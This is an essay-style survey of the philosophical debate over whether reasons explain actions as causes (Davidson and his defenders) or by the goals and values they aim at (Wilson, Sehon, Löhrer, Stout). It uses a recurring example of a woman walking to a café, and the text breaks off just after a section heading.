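# Do reasons explain actions by their causes or by the value they aim at?

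## Acting for a reason, and the question of how reasons explain

People usually explain what someone did by giving that person's own reason for doing it. Philosophers call this a reason explanation, and they disagree about how it explains. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson took it to be a causal explanation, on which the agent's belief and desire brought the action about. George Wilson, Scott Sehon and Guido Löhrer take it to be teleological, which means that it explains the action by the goal at which the agent directed her behaviour. Both sides accept that human behaviour has causes, in the brain and elsewhere, but they disagree about whether we are citing a cause when we give a person's reason.

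Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, gives the example of a woman who walks to a café to meet her friends. She would also like a coffee, and she knows the café serves it. Meeting her friends and getting a coffee would each be a sensible reason to go, but today she goes only to meet her friends.

### Actions and reasons

Her walk is an action. If she slips on the doorstep and falls against the door, her body also moves, but the fall is something that happens to her. Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose later work shaped the early debate, asked what is left of my raising my arm if we take away the fact that my arm goes up. Most philosophers who took up the question start from the idea that an intentional action is something an agent does for a reason.

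Elizabeth Anscombe, Wittgenstein's pupil and translator, turned this into a test in her book *Intention* (1957). On her account, an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for a reason. If we ask a woman why she is putting on her coat, she might answer that she is going to the café to meet her friends. Suppose that on the way she treads on a neighbour's seedlings, and the neighbour asks why. If she can honestly say that she had no idea she was doing it, she did not tread on them intentionally, even though she was intentionally walking to the café with the same steps. So whether an action counts as intentional depends on how we describe it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry explains.

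The friends and the coffee both count in favour of going. A consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it, is a justifying reason (many philosophers say "normative reason"). The reason for which the agent in fact acts is her motivating reason. The woman has two justifying reasons and acts on one. Justifying and motivating reasons can differ more than this. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* entry, a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity, but the government introduces it because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar ones. Reducing obesity is a good reason for the tax, but it is not the government's reason. The café case also leaves out that people can act for several reasons at once, like the person in the same entry who vacuums early both because there won't be time later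 and to annoy an inconsiderate neighbour.

A reason also differs from the agent's belief that she has one. Suppose the friends have called the meeting off and the woman has not seen the message. Their company no longer counts in favour of going, since she will not find them there, but she does not go on a whim. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, discusses a similar case, in which Erin leaves a room because she wrongly thinks the meeting is over. Erin takes the end of the meeting, not some fact about her own mind, to count in favour of leaving. Hieronymi argues that if our beliefs were themselves what counted in favour of acting, we could not learn more about what we have reason to do by making those beliefs more accurate, and plainly we can. But the end of the meeting cannot explain why Erin left, because the meeting had not ended. She seems to have left because she *thought* it had.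 Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher, accepts that something false can explain an action, which Hieronymi considers a serious drawback of his view.

Philosophers call Erin's belief that her friends are at the café and her desire to meet them propositional attitudes, meaning mental states with a content. Davidson identified an agent's reason with a pair of such states, a belief and a desire. Many later critics think this gets reasons wrong, since what speaks for going is that her friends are there, not that Erin believes it. Glock (2014), in *Reasons for Action*, locates the real conflict between Davidson and Wittgenstein's followers in this disagreement about what reasons are. The objection is serious, but it does not settle how reasons explain actions. Even if Erin's reason is a fact about her friends, one can still hold that her knowing this fact and wanting their company together explain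 her going in the way a cause explains its effect.

### "Because she wanted to" and "in order to"

We can say that the woman went to the café because she wanted to meet her friends, or that she went in order to meet her friends. Both sentences give her reason equally well, and in conversation nobody would care which one a speaker chose.

But the "because" sentence mentions a state of mind that she was in before she set out. The "in order to" sentence mentions no state of mind, only a state of affairs later than the walk, her being with her friends. Even if her friends don't turn up and this never comes about, it is still true that she went in order to meet them. An explanation that cites the goal at which an agent directed her behaviour is called a teleological explanation. "Purpose" can mean the same as "goal" here, but a biological function is different, since a heart has the function of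 pumping blood without aiming at anything.

Philosophers disagree about which sentence shows what makes the explanation true. Causalists treat "in order to" as shorthand for a causal claim. Löhrer cites a translation proposed by Alfred Mele, a leading defender of the causal view, on which someone does a thing in order to reach a goal if and only if her desire for the goal and her belief that the act will serve it cause her to do it. On this translation, a causal fact makes the teleological sentence true. Teleologists such as Sehon hold that no translation of this kind succeeds. In their view, the explanation is true simply because the woman directed her walk at meeting her friends, and mentioning what she wanted serves to identify that goal for the hearer.

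Ordinary usage gives each side some support. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, points out that people constantly explain what they do with phrases like "to get home as early as possible" or "because she's my sister", and that these explain well enough without mentioning beliefs and desires. The claim that they abbreviate a longer psychological explanation may reflect only a theorist's preference. But "to meet her friends" would not explain why a woman walked to a café if she had no idea she would meet them there. Alvarez reports the reply that an explanation can presuppose that the agent had certain beliefs without those beliefs being what explains the action.

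The two forms of explanation also usually lead to the same predictions. If she went in order to meet her friends, she would, other things being equal, have gone to the cinema had they been meeting there. A causalist who cites her desire and her belief about where her friends are will say the same. So the disagreement is more about the kind of fact we state when we explain an action by a reason than about what people will do.

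### The view that reasons cannot be causes

For most of modern philosophy, the causal view had little competition. According to Glock, philosophers from Descartes through Hobbes, Locke and Hume to Mill took actions to be bodily movements caused by inner acts of will. Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) and Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) discredited the idea of such inner acts, and the anti-causal view dominated during the 1950s and early 1960s, especially in Britain. Alvarez calls this consensus exceptional.

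Among its supporters, William Dray and Peter Winch were interested in history and the social sciences. They revived an older German claim that understanding a human action differs from finding the causes of a natural event. The logical positivist Carl Hempel had attacked that claim in 1942 in defense of the unity of science. Anscombe, Anthony Kenny and A. I. Melden came to the view through moral psychology and the problem of freedom. Much of the work appeared in the series *Studies in Philosophical Psychology*, and Davidson later recalled the movement as a current of "small red books".

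The consensus was looser than its later reputation suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action notes that it is not clear that Anscombe and Ryle held all the theses Davidson later attacked. Anscombe allowed for "mental causes", as when someone sees something, jumps, and knocks a cup off the table. Glock finds a passage in *Intention* that suggests such causes can produce intentional actions. Melden more clearly held the views Davidson criticized.

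Melden's *Free Action* (1961) contains the best-known form of the logical connection argument. It starts from David Hume's point that a cause must be distinct from its effect. We can describe the striking of a match without mentioning its lighting, and vice versa, and only experience teaches us that they go together. Melden then considers a driver who raises an arm to signal a turn. The driver's motive is a motive *for raising the arm*, and nobody can say which motive it is without mentioning the action. The motive and the action are therefore connected by logic, or by meaning. Causes and effects are not connected in this way, so Melden concludes that the motive does not cause the action. The same reasoning applies to the woman's desire to go to the café, which is the desire it is because going there would satisfy it.

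Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, distinguishes different versions of the argument. In one version, giving a reason only redescribes the action, so there is just one event, whereas causation requires two. In another, statements of reasons are true by virtue of meaning, whereas causal statements are always empirical.

An obvious difficulty is that people often want to do something and then don't do it, so the desire cannot logically guarantee the action. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright later proposed a version that allows for this, in which part of what "intend" means is that someone who intends to do a thing at a certain time will do it unless something prevents her. This is surely partly right. If the woman said she wanted to meet her friends, had the afternoon free, and made no move to go, we would begin to doubt that she wanted to. Glock accepts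 this but still thinks the causal view survives. On his reading, von Wright's version shows that we talk about reasons and actions differently from other causes and effects, which is compatible with reasons being causes. Annette Stoop (later Annette Baier) had already criticized Melden's reasoning in 1962, and Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causal connections hold between the events themselves.

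Philosophers at the time had other grounds for doubting that reasons are causes. Many thought that causes require laws, and no law connects wanting to see one's friends with walking to cafés. The woman also knows why she is going without having to look for evidence, whereas a claim about causes is normally a hypothesis that evidence may overturn.

### Davidson's reversal, and the return of purposes

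An example in *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the episode, shows how far opinion had moved. Many philosophers in 1963 believed that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not present the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Davidson defended what he called the ancient and commonsense position that it does. The woman has two reasons for going to the café and goes for only one of them. Besides answering his opponents' arguments, Davidson asked them what the "because" in "she went because of her friends" is if it is not causal.

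Davidson's article made causalism the majority view again, and philosophers came to treat it as nearly a truism. Giuseppina D'Oro has suggested that the arguments alone do not explain this, and that philosophers had meanwhile come to see their task as revising our concepts rather than describing them. Glock is not persuaded, since Davidson wanted to spell out common sense rather than replace it, and in that respect was close to the philosophers he was attacking.

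Opposition to the causal theory returned in the late 1980s. Wilson, in *The Intentionality of Human Action* (revised edition, 1989), and later Sehon, in *Teleological Realism* (2005), argued that purposes explain actions in a way that no account of causes captures. Löhrer adds that a goal explains an action by being the most valuable thing the agent could have aimed at. D'Oro and Constantine Sandis, whose collection *Reasons and Causes* (2013) is discussed in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, describe the period as an anti-causalist backlash that has brought the philosophy of action closer to moral philosophy. The backlash has not displaced the causal theory, which is probably still the most widely accepted. In *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, Fritts records a standing complaint that defenders of non-causal accounts spend their effort attacking the causal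 theory and lack a positive thesis of their own.

### What depends on the answer

Whether reasons explain actions as causes bears on how everyday psychology relates to the physical sciences. *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, by Stoutland, reports Sehon's argument that if our everyday explanations of behaviour were causal, common-sense psychology would reduce to physical science, which Sehon denies. The inference from causes to reduction is open to doubt. Stoutland thinks that many everyday explanations are causal, though in a different sense from those of physical science. Davidson held that every mental event is also a physical event, so a reason can be a cause without any non-physical forces at work. But he also held that no strict laws link the mental description of an event to the physical one, and without such laws there is no reduction. A causalist therefore need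 not expect neuroscience to replace explanations that cite reasons. Davidson's position does require each mental event to be a physical one, however, and Sehon has challenged this too, arguing that mental states could exist without being identical to physical states.

The answer also affects what a being must be like to act for reasons. On Davidson's view, it must have beliefs and desires that produce its behaviour. Teleologists hold that it must direct its behaviour at goals, which we can check by asking what goal makes best sense of its behaviour in the circumstances. Ants building nests and cats stalking birds act in a sense that a fire burning a log does not. Whether they act for reasons is harder to say, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that similar questions arise for children and robots. Davidson denied that creatures without language have any thoughts. Wittgenstein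 allowed animals simple beliefs and intentions, of the kind a creature can express in its behaviour without words.

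## The causal theory, on which beliefs and desires explain by causing

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, second edition, 2001), Davidson asks how a reason relates to an action when it explains the action by being the agent's reason for it. He first says what such a reason consists of, then spends most of the article defending the claim that it causes the action.

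### Primary reasons

To explain the woman's walk to the café, we have to say what about it appealed to her, not just that it did. Davidson concludes that anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude (a "pro attitude") to actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He calls this pair her primary reason. The woman has a pro attitude to actions that will bring her together with her friends, and she believes that walking to the café is one of them. Her taste for coffee and her belief that the café serves it make up another primary reason for the same walk.

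Davidson counts moral views, social conventions, lifelong tastes and passing whims as pro attitudes, so the term covers far more than desires in the everyday sense. Someone can also have a pro attitude toward an action without judging it worthwhile. A man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, yet not think it worth doing even when he gives in. This broad definition makes it easier to accept that every reason involves a pro attitude, but it also makes that claim less informative. Davidson grants that "because I wanted to" often adds little to the fact that the action was intentional.

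The woman's wish to see her friends is general, and any number of walks would have satisfied it equally well, but her action is one particular walk, begun at a precise moment and along one route. Her belief connects the wish to this walk only under a certain description of the walk. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's wanting to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler. Similarly, the woman's wish to see her friends explains why she walked to the café, but not why she trod on the neighbour's seedlings.

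Davidson holds that we understand how any reason explains an action if and only if we can see, at least roughly, how to construct a primary reason from it. People seldom mention both the desire and the belief that make up a primary reason. Someone who says he is weeding because he wants a beautiful lawn leaves out the obvious belief that weeding will help. We can explain a man's leaving a party by his claustrophobia because we know that people want to get away from what they fear. Even "You stepped on my toes", which mentions no state of mind, explains why I stepped on yours only if I believed that you had stepped on mine. The belief explains my action whether it is true or false, so Davidson can easily handle cases like Erin's, in which she leaves because she wrongly thinks the meeting is over.

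### From having a reason to acting on it

A primary reason shows that the agent saw something in favor of the action. Some of Davidson's opponents thought that a reason explains an action simply by justifying it in this way. But the woman has two primary reasons that make sense of her walk, and she acts on only one. According to Davidson, the primary reason for an action is its cause, so she went *because* she wanted to meet her friends only if that reason caused her to go.

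He argues that, without a satisfactory alternative, only the causal account promises to explain the "because". He does not prove that no alternative is possible. Several philosophers have since offered non-causal accounts, so his argument is only as strong as the objections to them.

Davidson's opponents had already suggested that a reason explains an action by placing it in a wider pattern. When we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal, the movement makes sense. Davidson agrees, but asks what the pattern is. Melden's driver is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal and how to do it, and raises his arm. All of this could also be true of a driver who raised his arm to wave to a friend. Cause and effect also form a pattern, which we understand as well as any other. Anyone who thinks reasons and actions form a different pattern has to say what it is.

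One objection is that the woman knows her reason without looking for evidence. Davidson replies that people can be wrong about their reasons, particularly when they prefer one of two motives. Someone who poisons Charles may believe that she did it to spare him pain when she really wanted him out of the way. This fits a causal view, although people could presumably be mistaken about a non-causal fact too. Davidson adds that a single case often convinces us that one thing caused another, without repeated observations. Speaks finds this incomplete because it does not explain how people could know the causes of their own behaviour without observation.

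Melden also feared that if desires caused our conduct, we would be helpless victims of what goes on inside us. Davidson thinks this fear assumes that someone brings about every cause. The woman's desire to see her friends is a state of the woman herself, and it does not make her do things the way another person might.

These theses give necessary conditions for acting for a reason, and Davidson does not say that they are sufficient. A belief and a desire must also cause the action "in the right way", a phrase he later despaired of spelling out. In the 1963 article he had looked forward to a full set of sufficient conditions, but ten years later he concluded that nobody could give one without using the notion of intention itself.

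### Why a logical connection does not rule out a causal one

Melden argued that a desire cannot cause the action it is a desire for, because we cannot identify the desire without mentioning the action. Davidson replies that if A caused B, we can describe A as "the cause of B" and say "The cause of B caused B". This sentence is true by virtue of its meaning, but it is about the same two events, and A still caused B.

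Whether a causal statement is true depends on which events it is about, but whether it is true by virtue of meaning depends on how we describe those events. The words "her desire to go to the café" and "her going to the café" are connected in meaning, but the desire may still have caused her to go. We often describe an event by mentioning its cause. When we say that a man was burned, for example, we describe his injury by what produced it, even though the heat and the injury are separate events.

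An opponent could still object that, even if a desire can cause an action, citing it explains very little, much as we explain very little by saying that a tablet dissolved because it was soluble. Davidson replies that the only test of solubility is whether the thing dissolves, whereas a desire shows itself in many ways. The woman's wish to see her friends would also show in her disappointment if they cancelled. So when we cite her wish, we say more than that she was disposed to walk to the café.

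The reply removes an obstacle to the causal view but does not show that the view is true. It also relies on a distinction between an event and our descriptions of it. Davidson later admitted that in 1963 he had no definite idea what he meant by the description of an event, and he worked one out in essays over the following years.

### How a mental event can be a physical event

Davidson agrees with his opponents that causes require laws, but he interprets the requirement weakly. If one event caused another, some law covers the two events under some description, which need not be the one we used. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. The laws that cover reasons and actions may likewise use only neurological, chemical or physical terms.

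In 1970 this became an argument about mind and body. Davidson, in *Mental Events*, starts from three principles that seem to conflict:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or are effects of them.
2. Where one event causes another, a strict law covers them. A strict law, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* entry explains, states without exceptions the conditions under which an effect will occur.
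3. No strict laws allow us to predict and explain mental events described in mental terms.

Suppose the woman notices that it is three o'clock, and her noticing this causes her feet to move. By the second principle, a strict law covers both events. By the third, this law cannot describe the first event as a case of noticing something, so it must apply to the event under some other description. According to another survey, *Anomalous Monism*, strict laws belong only to fundamental physics, so the event must also have a physical description. For Davidson, any event with a physical description is physical. Her noticing the time is therefore both a mental event and a physical one.

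An event here is a particular, dated occurrence. Davidson identifies this woman's noticing the time this afternoon with a particular physical event. He does not identify noticing the time in general with a kind of brain event, because that would require the laws he denies. He calls the position anomalous monism. It is a monism because every event is physical, and anomalous because mental events, described as mental, fall under no strict laws. He allows that the mental depends on the physical, in that two events cannot differ mentally without differing physically.

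The argument depends mainly on the denial of strict mental laws. Davidson considers how we might define, without mental terms, a man's believing that there is life on Mars. We could say that he produces the sound "yes" when he hears a certain question. But this shows that he has the belief only if he understands English and means to answer, and each further repair brings in another mental condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* entry quotes his example of a man who wants an acorn omelette, and who will generally eat one if he has the chance and no other desire overrides. With this truism, unlike a law about falling bodies, we can't tell in advance whether the conditions hold. To find out what the man wants, we have to interpret his desires, beliefs and actions together in a way that makes him reasonably coherent, which we don't have to do for the objects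 that physics studies.

Davidson did not claim to have proved this, and he took the other two principles as assumptions. The most common objection is that, if he is right, the content of a desire seems to play no part in causing the action, even though the content is what we mention when we give someone's reason. The woman's desire causes her walk because the two events fall under a physical law, and that law contains nothing about its being a desire *to meet her friends*. Stueber (2019), in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*, connects this objection with Jaegwon Kim's argument that if physical causes account for everything that happens in the physical world, it is unclear what mentioning mental properties adds to the causal story.

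Davidson answered that events cause other events, but not in virtue of their properties, mental or physical. Explanations, unlike causal relations, depend on how we describe events. We can explain the walk by the desire because of the rough generalisation that people normally do what they think will get them what they want. Stueber accepts that this is consistent but thinks it fits science badly. Medical researchers want to know why *Helicobacter pylori* can cause ulcers in an acid stomach, and they expect an answer that mentions properties of the bacterium. The objection seems strong, but it applies to Davidson's account of causation, and a causalist who holds that properties matter to causation could still say that reasons are causes.

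### "In order to" as a causal claim

Causalists accept that people act for the sake of goals. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, defines causalism as the view that explanations of intentional action are both causal and teleological. Causalists need an account of "in order to" that uses only causes. Alston (1986) quotes one that Alvin Goldman gave in 1970, in *An Action-Plan Interpretation of Purposive Explanations of Actions*. On Goldman's account, if someone flipped a switch in order to turn on the light, then wanting the light on and believing that flipping the switch would turn it on caused them to flip it.

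This says only what follows from the "in order to" claim, and a full analysis has to run in both directions. With the usual qualification about the route, it becomes a biconditional:

*S does A in order to reach G if and only if S's desire for G and S's belief that doing A will serve G cause S, in the right way, to do A.*

"Serve" has to be understood broadly. Turning a key makes the motor start, while opening the refrigerator only puts someone in a position to get a beer. In another of Alston's examples, a man says "That's very nice" in order to be polite, and saying it is itself the polite act.

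The biconditional would be false if someone could act for the sake of a goal without such a desire and belief causing the action, since the causal condition would then not be necessary. It would also be false if the desire and belief could cause the action without the agent acting for that goal, since the condition would then not be sufficient.

Even a biconditional without counterexamples would not settle the dispute, because a teleologist could accept that the causal and teleological claims are always true together while denying that the causal claim is more basic. The causalist has to add that the causes *make* the teleological claim true, and has to explain "in the right way" without relying on the idea of a goal. *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* considers how Davidson would respond to the proposal that acting intentionally is acting in order to do something. He would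 probably regard it as an early stage of his own theory, and go on to analyse "in order to" in terms of beliefs and desires that cause the action.

### What does the causing

Beliefs and desires are states, and the woman may have wanted to see her friends all week, so her desire alone may not explain why she sets out now. Davidson notes that we often cite states as causes, as when we say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. But he accepts that a state causes something only given some earlier event. In Melden's example, the event is the driver noticing that his turn is coming up. Elsewhere in the article, though, Davidson writes as if reasons were themselves events.

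Later causalists disagree about how beliefs and desires, which are states, can cause actions, as Alvarez describes in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*. Some treat the belief and desire as standing conditions that produce the action together with a triggering event. Others call states causes without qualification, or count them as a kind of event. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* mentions theorists who replace the pair with a single state of intention or a plan. Davidson moved some way towards their view. In 1963 he denied that an intention was a state of any kind, but by 1978 he regarded intending as the basic notion.

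Alvarez doubts that a reason could be a mental state. When we say that the woman's believing her friends were there explains her walk, we can always replace the phrase with "the fact that she believed her friends were there". On this view, a fact about her mind explains the walk. Facts have no location and don't push anything, so Davidson's claim that reasons are causes would be false as it stands. A causalist can still say that the "because" in a reason explanation is causal, and Alvarez lists several such proposals. According to one, the facts we cite are causally relevant to what the agent did. According to another, reason explanations imply that the agent would have acted differently had things been otherwise, and empirical generalisations support this.

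Causalists can also say that, although the reason is a fact, the fact implies that there are mental states that cause the action. Many then identify these states with states of the nervous system, or hold that the nervous system realises them. Alvarez objects that states of the nervous system cause the woman's legs to move, which is not the same as her action of moving them. Davidson held that when I raise my arm, my raising it and its rising are the same event. Alvarez thinks this is absurd, because it would make causing an event identical with the event caused.

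The distinction looks sound, but it may weaken the causal theory less than Alvarez suggests. Alston observes that we often explain a whole process by what started it, as when we explain why a house burned down by saying how the fire began. If the woman's desire and belief led her to form the intention that set her legs in motion, we could explain her moving them in the same way.

Alston had a different worry, about time. If I say that I am opening the window to get some fresh air, I seem to be telling you what I am trying to do now, and nothing about what led up to it. Yet he also thought that a reason explanation must identify what is responsible for the agent's doing this rather than something else. He therefore looked for the cause in an intention that guides the action throughout, as an intention to bake a cake continues after the baker has picked up the flour.

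### Three claims under one name

In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru separates several claims that Davidson argued for together. One of them, basic causalism, is that the reasons for which we act cause our actions. Capraru takes this to mean that our *having* the reasons causes our actions, which leaves open whether having a reason is a state, a fact or something else.

According to essential causalism, a reason is the one the agent acted on because it caused the action. Of the woman's two reasons, only her wish to meet her friends is the reason why she went, and on this view that is because the wish caused her to go. Someone could accept basic causalism but reject this view. They could hold instead that the wish caused her walk but was her reason because she directed the walk at meeting her friends.

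Conceptual causalism is the view that causation is part of our concept of acting for a reason. Davidson held this view too, and later wrote that "A reason is a rational cause". Conceptual causalism could be false even if essential causalism is true, just as people had a concept of water long before anyone knew that water is H₂O. The causal biconditional for "in order to" supports conceptual causalism if we read it as an account of what the phrase means, but only essential causalism if we read it as an account of what makes such statements true. Evidence about how people ordinarily explain actions is most directly relevant to the conceptual claim.

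The argument from the woman's two reasons supports essential causalism, because it concerns what distinguishes the reason she acted on. A successful non-causal account of that distinction would therefore undermine both essential and conceptual causalism. It would not undermine basic causalism, because the reason she acted on could still be among the causes of her walk. Cases in which a belief and desire cause the right result in the wrong way don't undermine basic causalism either. Basic causalism is the claim that the reasons we act on are causes, which does not imply that every belief and desire that causes an action is a reason for it. But these cases do show that a definition of acting for a reason must mention more than causation.

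Opponents of the causal theory reject different parts of it. On Capraru's reading, Sehon rejects all three claims, while Wilson mainly attacks the conceptual claim and has suggested that basic causalism could be right. The American philosopher Carl Ginet denies that reasons cause free actions, but is willing to consider both basic and essential causalism for actions that are not free.

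## The teleological theory, on which purposes and values explain

Wilson and Sehon hold that the woman directed her walk at meeting her friends, and that this is a basic fact about her behaviour which no causal analysis can capture. Löhrer agrees, and adds that her walk could have served different goals, and which one explains it depends on how valuable they were.

### Directing behaviour at a goal

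Wilson starts from four ways of stating someone's purpose, which he treats as equivalent, with some qualifications. We can say that the woman walked to the café in order to meet her friends, that she walked there for the purpose of meeting them, that in walking there she intended to meet them, or that she walked there with the intention of meeting them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson takes these statements to mean that she directed her act of walking at the objective of meeting her friends.

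For Wilson, the intention is about this particular walk. The woman may believe that walking to cafés is a good way to meet friends, but that belief concerns walks in general, and she could hold it while taking this walk for some other reason. If she intends *of this walk* that it bring her to her friends, her intention already picks out the walk. *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* suggests that Wilson therefore needs no causal relation to connect the intention to the walk. But she could also hope of this walk that it will bring her luck, without taking it for that purpose. On his account, her attitude is an intention and not just a hope because she consciously directs her movements at the goal. Wilson therefore treats directing as a basic notion that we cannot reduce to having certain beliefs and desires.

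Sehon (2008), in *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, considers everyday explanations such as "Josephine went upstairs to get her shoes" and "Hayden shucked corn because his father told him to". Sehon takes the second to mean that Hayden shucked corn in order to do what his father had asked. On his view, both sentences tell us what the person was trying to accomplish. If we mention a desire, we identify the goal and may also show why the agent valued it.

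Some reasons fit this form less easily. Stoutland describes waving at a friend across the street because the friend has waved at him. He is responding to something that has just happened, and need not be trying to bring anything about. Sehon could say that the goal is to greet the friend, and that Stoutland moves his arm to do so. Stoutland would reply that this only says he was waving, and leaves out why. He seems right that we often want to know more than the goal. Sehon can partly accommodate this, because he says that an agent's reason is whatever made the goal valuable from her perspective, and the friend's wave could be what made waving back worthwhile.

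The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes Brian McLaughlin's different argument that purposes are not causes. If the woman walked to the café for the purpose of meeting her friends, then in walking there she was trying to meet them, and her walk was at least part of the attempt. A cause must be wholly distinct from its effect, so the attempt did not cause the walk. This seems correct, but it doesn't count against the usual causal theory. Causalists say that her desire caused the walk, and the desire is not part of the walk.

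### Physical causes, and the case against reduction

Sehon (2005), in *Teleological Realism*, accepts that human beings are physical objects and that physical science should be able to explain their behaviour. Stoutland quotes his example of a woman who walks to a cooler to get a beer. We can suppose that something she sensed set off a chain of events in her brain and nervous system that ended in her walk. "To get a beer" doesn't describe this chain, and Sehon thinks it isn't meant to. Charles Taylor, an earlier opponent of the causal theory, had concluded in 1964 that reasons bring actions about in some non-causal way, but nobody managed to say what that way could be. Sehon avoids the problem because he does not think goals bring about behaviour at all.

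If he is right, explanations by reasons cannot conflict with those of neuroscience. Jaegwon Kim has argued that one event cannot have two explanations that are both complete and independent of each other. If the woman's reason and her brain states were two separate causal explanations of her walk, it seems we would have to give one up, and we would hardly give up the neuroscience. But there is no conflict if "in order to meet her friends" answers a different question from the one neuroscience answers. Stoutland thinks causalists can avoid the conflict too, because the two explanations explain her behaviour under different descriptions, so both can be causal and complete.

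Sehon also argues directly that beliefs and desires are not causes. If they caused behaviour, he says, they would have to be brain states. But if neuroscientists never found brain states that we could plausibly identify with beliefs, we would conclude that beliefs are not brain states, rather than that nobody believes anything. Sehon adds that the claim that beliefs are brain states is philosophical, so its truth cannot depend on what neuroscientists find. Since it would be false if they found no such states, it must be false whatever they find. In *Teleological Realism*, a review of the book of the same name, Worley objects to the last step. The claim could be an ordinary hypothesis about why people's behaviour fits their beliefs and desires so well. It may turn out to be false, but that is no reason to think it false now. This objection seems decisive, and it leaves Sehon's case resting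 mainly on the failure of particular causal analyses, especially their failure to handle deviant causal chains.

Even if no causal analysis succeeds, reasons could still be causes. Abraham Roth points out that an explanation might be irreducibly teleological and also name a cause. When we say that an organism did something because it needed water, we may mean both that getting water was its goal and that the need triggered the behaviour.

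### Stout's causal teleology

Rowland Stout combines the two in a different way. In *The Teleological Explanation of Action* (1991), he argues that when we ask why someone moved as she did, we often want to know what made it happen, and that we accept her purpose as an answer. He concludes that explanations by purpose are causal. Sehon would reject this argument because he thinks we are asking about something else. But Stout disagrees mainly with Davidson, about what the reasons are.

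Suppose Boris returned a jacket because he could not afford it. Most philosophers would say that the more basic explanation is that Boris *thought* he could not afford it. Stout calls this step "the internalist shift" and rejects it. On his theory, an action results from a causal process that adapts what it produces to what is objectively rational, meaning what would in fact be best to do in the circumstances. The fact about Boris's finances can therefore explain his behaviour without his belief about them being the more basic explanation.

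Stout illustrates this with someone posting a letter so that Mr X will receive it. If Mr X had no postal address, the same process would have led the sender to ask somebody to take the letter to him. The process is sensitive to whether the postal service would deliver the letter, although the postal service is not part of the process. So the means vary with the circumstances to produce the same result.

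He also imagines a creature, the Blob, that appears in your garden. It crawls over the grass, and when you drop it in the swimming pool, it works out how to swim and climbs out. Stout thinks it is still too early to credit it with a purpose. Then it heads for a bowl of milk, and you move the bowl each time it gets close. The Blob fetches a six-foot stem of bamboo and jabs you in the shins whenever you approach, until it reaches the milk. You don't know how the Blob works inside, but you can see that it does whatever is the best way of getting the milk. Stout takes this as evidence of purpose, but evidence that would mislead us if the Blob only *seemed* to behave rationally. He thinks there has to be a real process that rationality governs. He contrasts his view with that of Daniel Dennett, who he thinks credits things with mental states on a rather arbitrary basis.

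On Stout's account, the future does not cause the past, even though the goal lies in the future. The process responds to the general fact that behaviour of this type leads to results of that type. The particular drink of milk that the Blob later enjoys has no influence on what it does beforehand. The circumstances that make one route to the milk better than another must also exist before the Blob takes that route.

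False beliefs are harder for Stout's theory to handle. Erin left the room because she wrongly thought the meeting was over, so her behaviour can't have been adapting to the fact that it was over. Stout says that we credit someone with a false belief when other facts explain her behaviour by a way of reasoning that works *as if* the belief were true. Erin's belief is then a feature of how her behaviour adapts to those other facts. A causalist could reply that this comes close to letting the belief explain why she left. Stout does not deny that beliefs and intentions are causes. He accepts as obvious that someone acts intentionally for a goal if and only if her intention to achieve it causes what she does in a non-deviant way. But he thinks this doesn't explain what acting for a goal is, because we can only say what someone intends if we already understand what it is to act purposefully.

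Stout (1996) defends the same theory at book length in *Things That Happen Because They Should*. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* distinguishes actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable from actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. Stout's process fits the first kind well, but when the woman considers whether to go out and decides it is worth it, her view of her reasons seems to matter as well as the reasons themselves.

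### Two principles and two rules

If the goal of an action is a basic fact, we still need a way to find out what it is. Sehon adapts Davidson's principle of charity, on which an interpreter should choose the reading of a person's behaviour that makes it most reasonable. A non-causalist can use this principle consistently. Kietzmann (2022) argues in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge* that Davidson's account of interpretation does not use his claim that reasons are causes.

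Ten-year-old Josephine is running outside to play with a friend when her father calls that she needs her shoes, which are upstairs. She goes upstairs, and we conclude that she went to get her shoes. But if we assumed she had strange enough beliefs, we could also say that she went upstairs to get to France or to become Pope. Nothing we have seen her do rules this out. Sehon thinks we reject such explanations because they make Josephine much less rational than we need to suppose she is. If she comes down with a toy and says she didn't hear her father, we change our minds about her goal, but we still look for the explanation that makes most sense of her.

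He divides this kind of rationality into two principles. Both take into account the agent's circumstances, what she is in a position to know, and her propositional attitudes, which Sehon calls her intentional states:

- **R1.** Agents act in ways that are appropriate for achieving their goals.
- **R2.** Agents have goals that are of value.

R1 concerns how well the behaviour suits the goal, and R2 concerns whether the goal is worth having. R1 and R2 are claims about agents. Sehon turns them into two rules for someone trying to explain a piece of behaviour A, which Löhrer takes over. Each assumes that the interpreter already has a workable theory of the agent's circumstances and attitudes:

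- **I1.** Find a goal G such that doing A is optimally appropriate for reaching G.
- **I2.** Find a goal G such that G is the most valuable state of affairs at which the agent could have directed A.

### From a good goal to the best one

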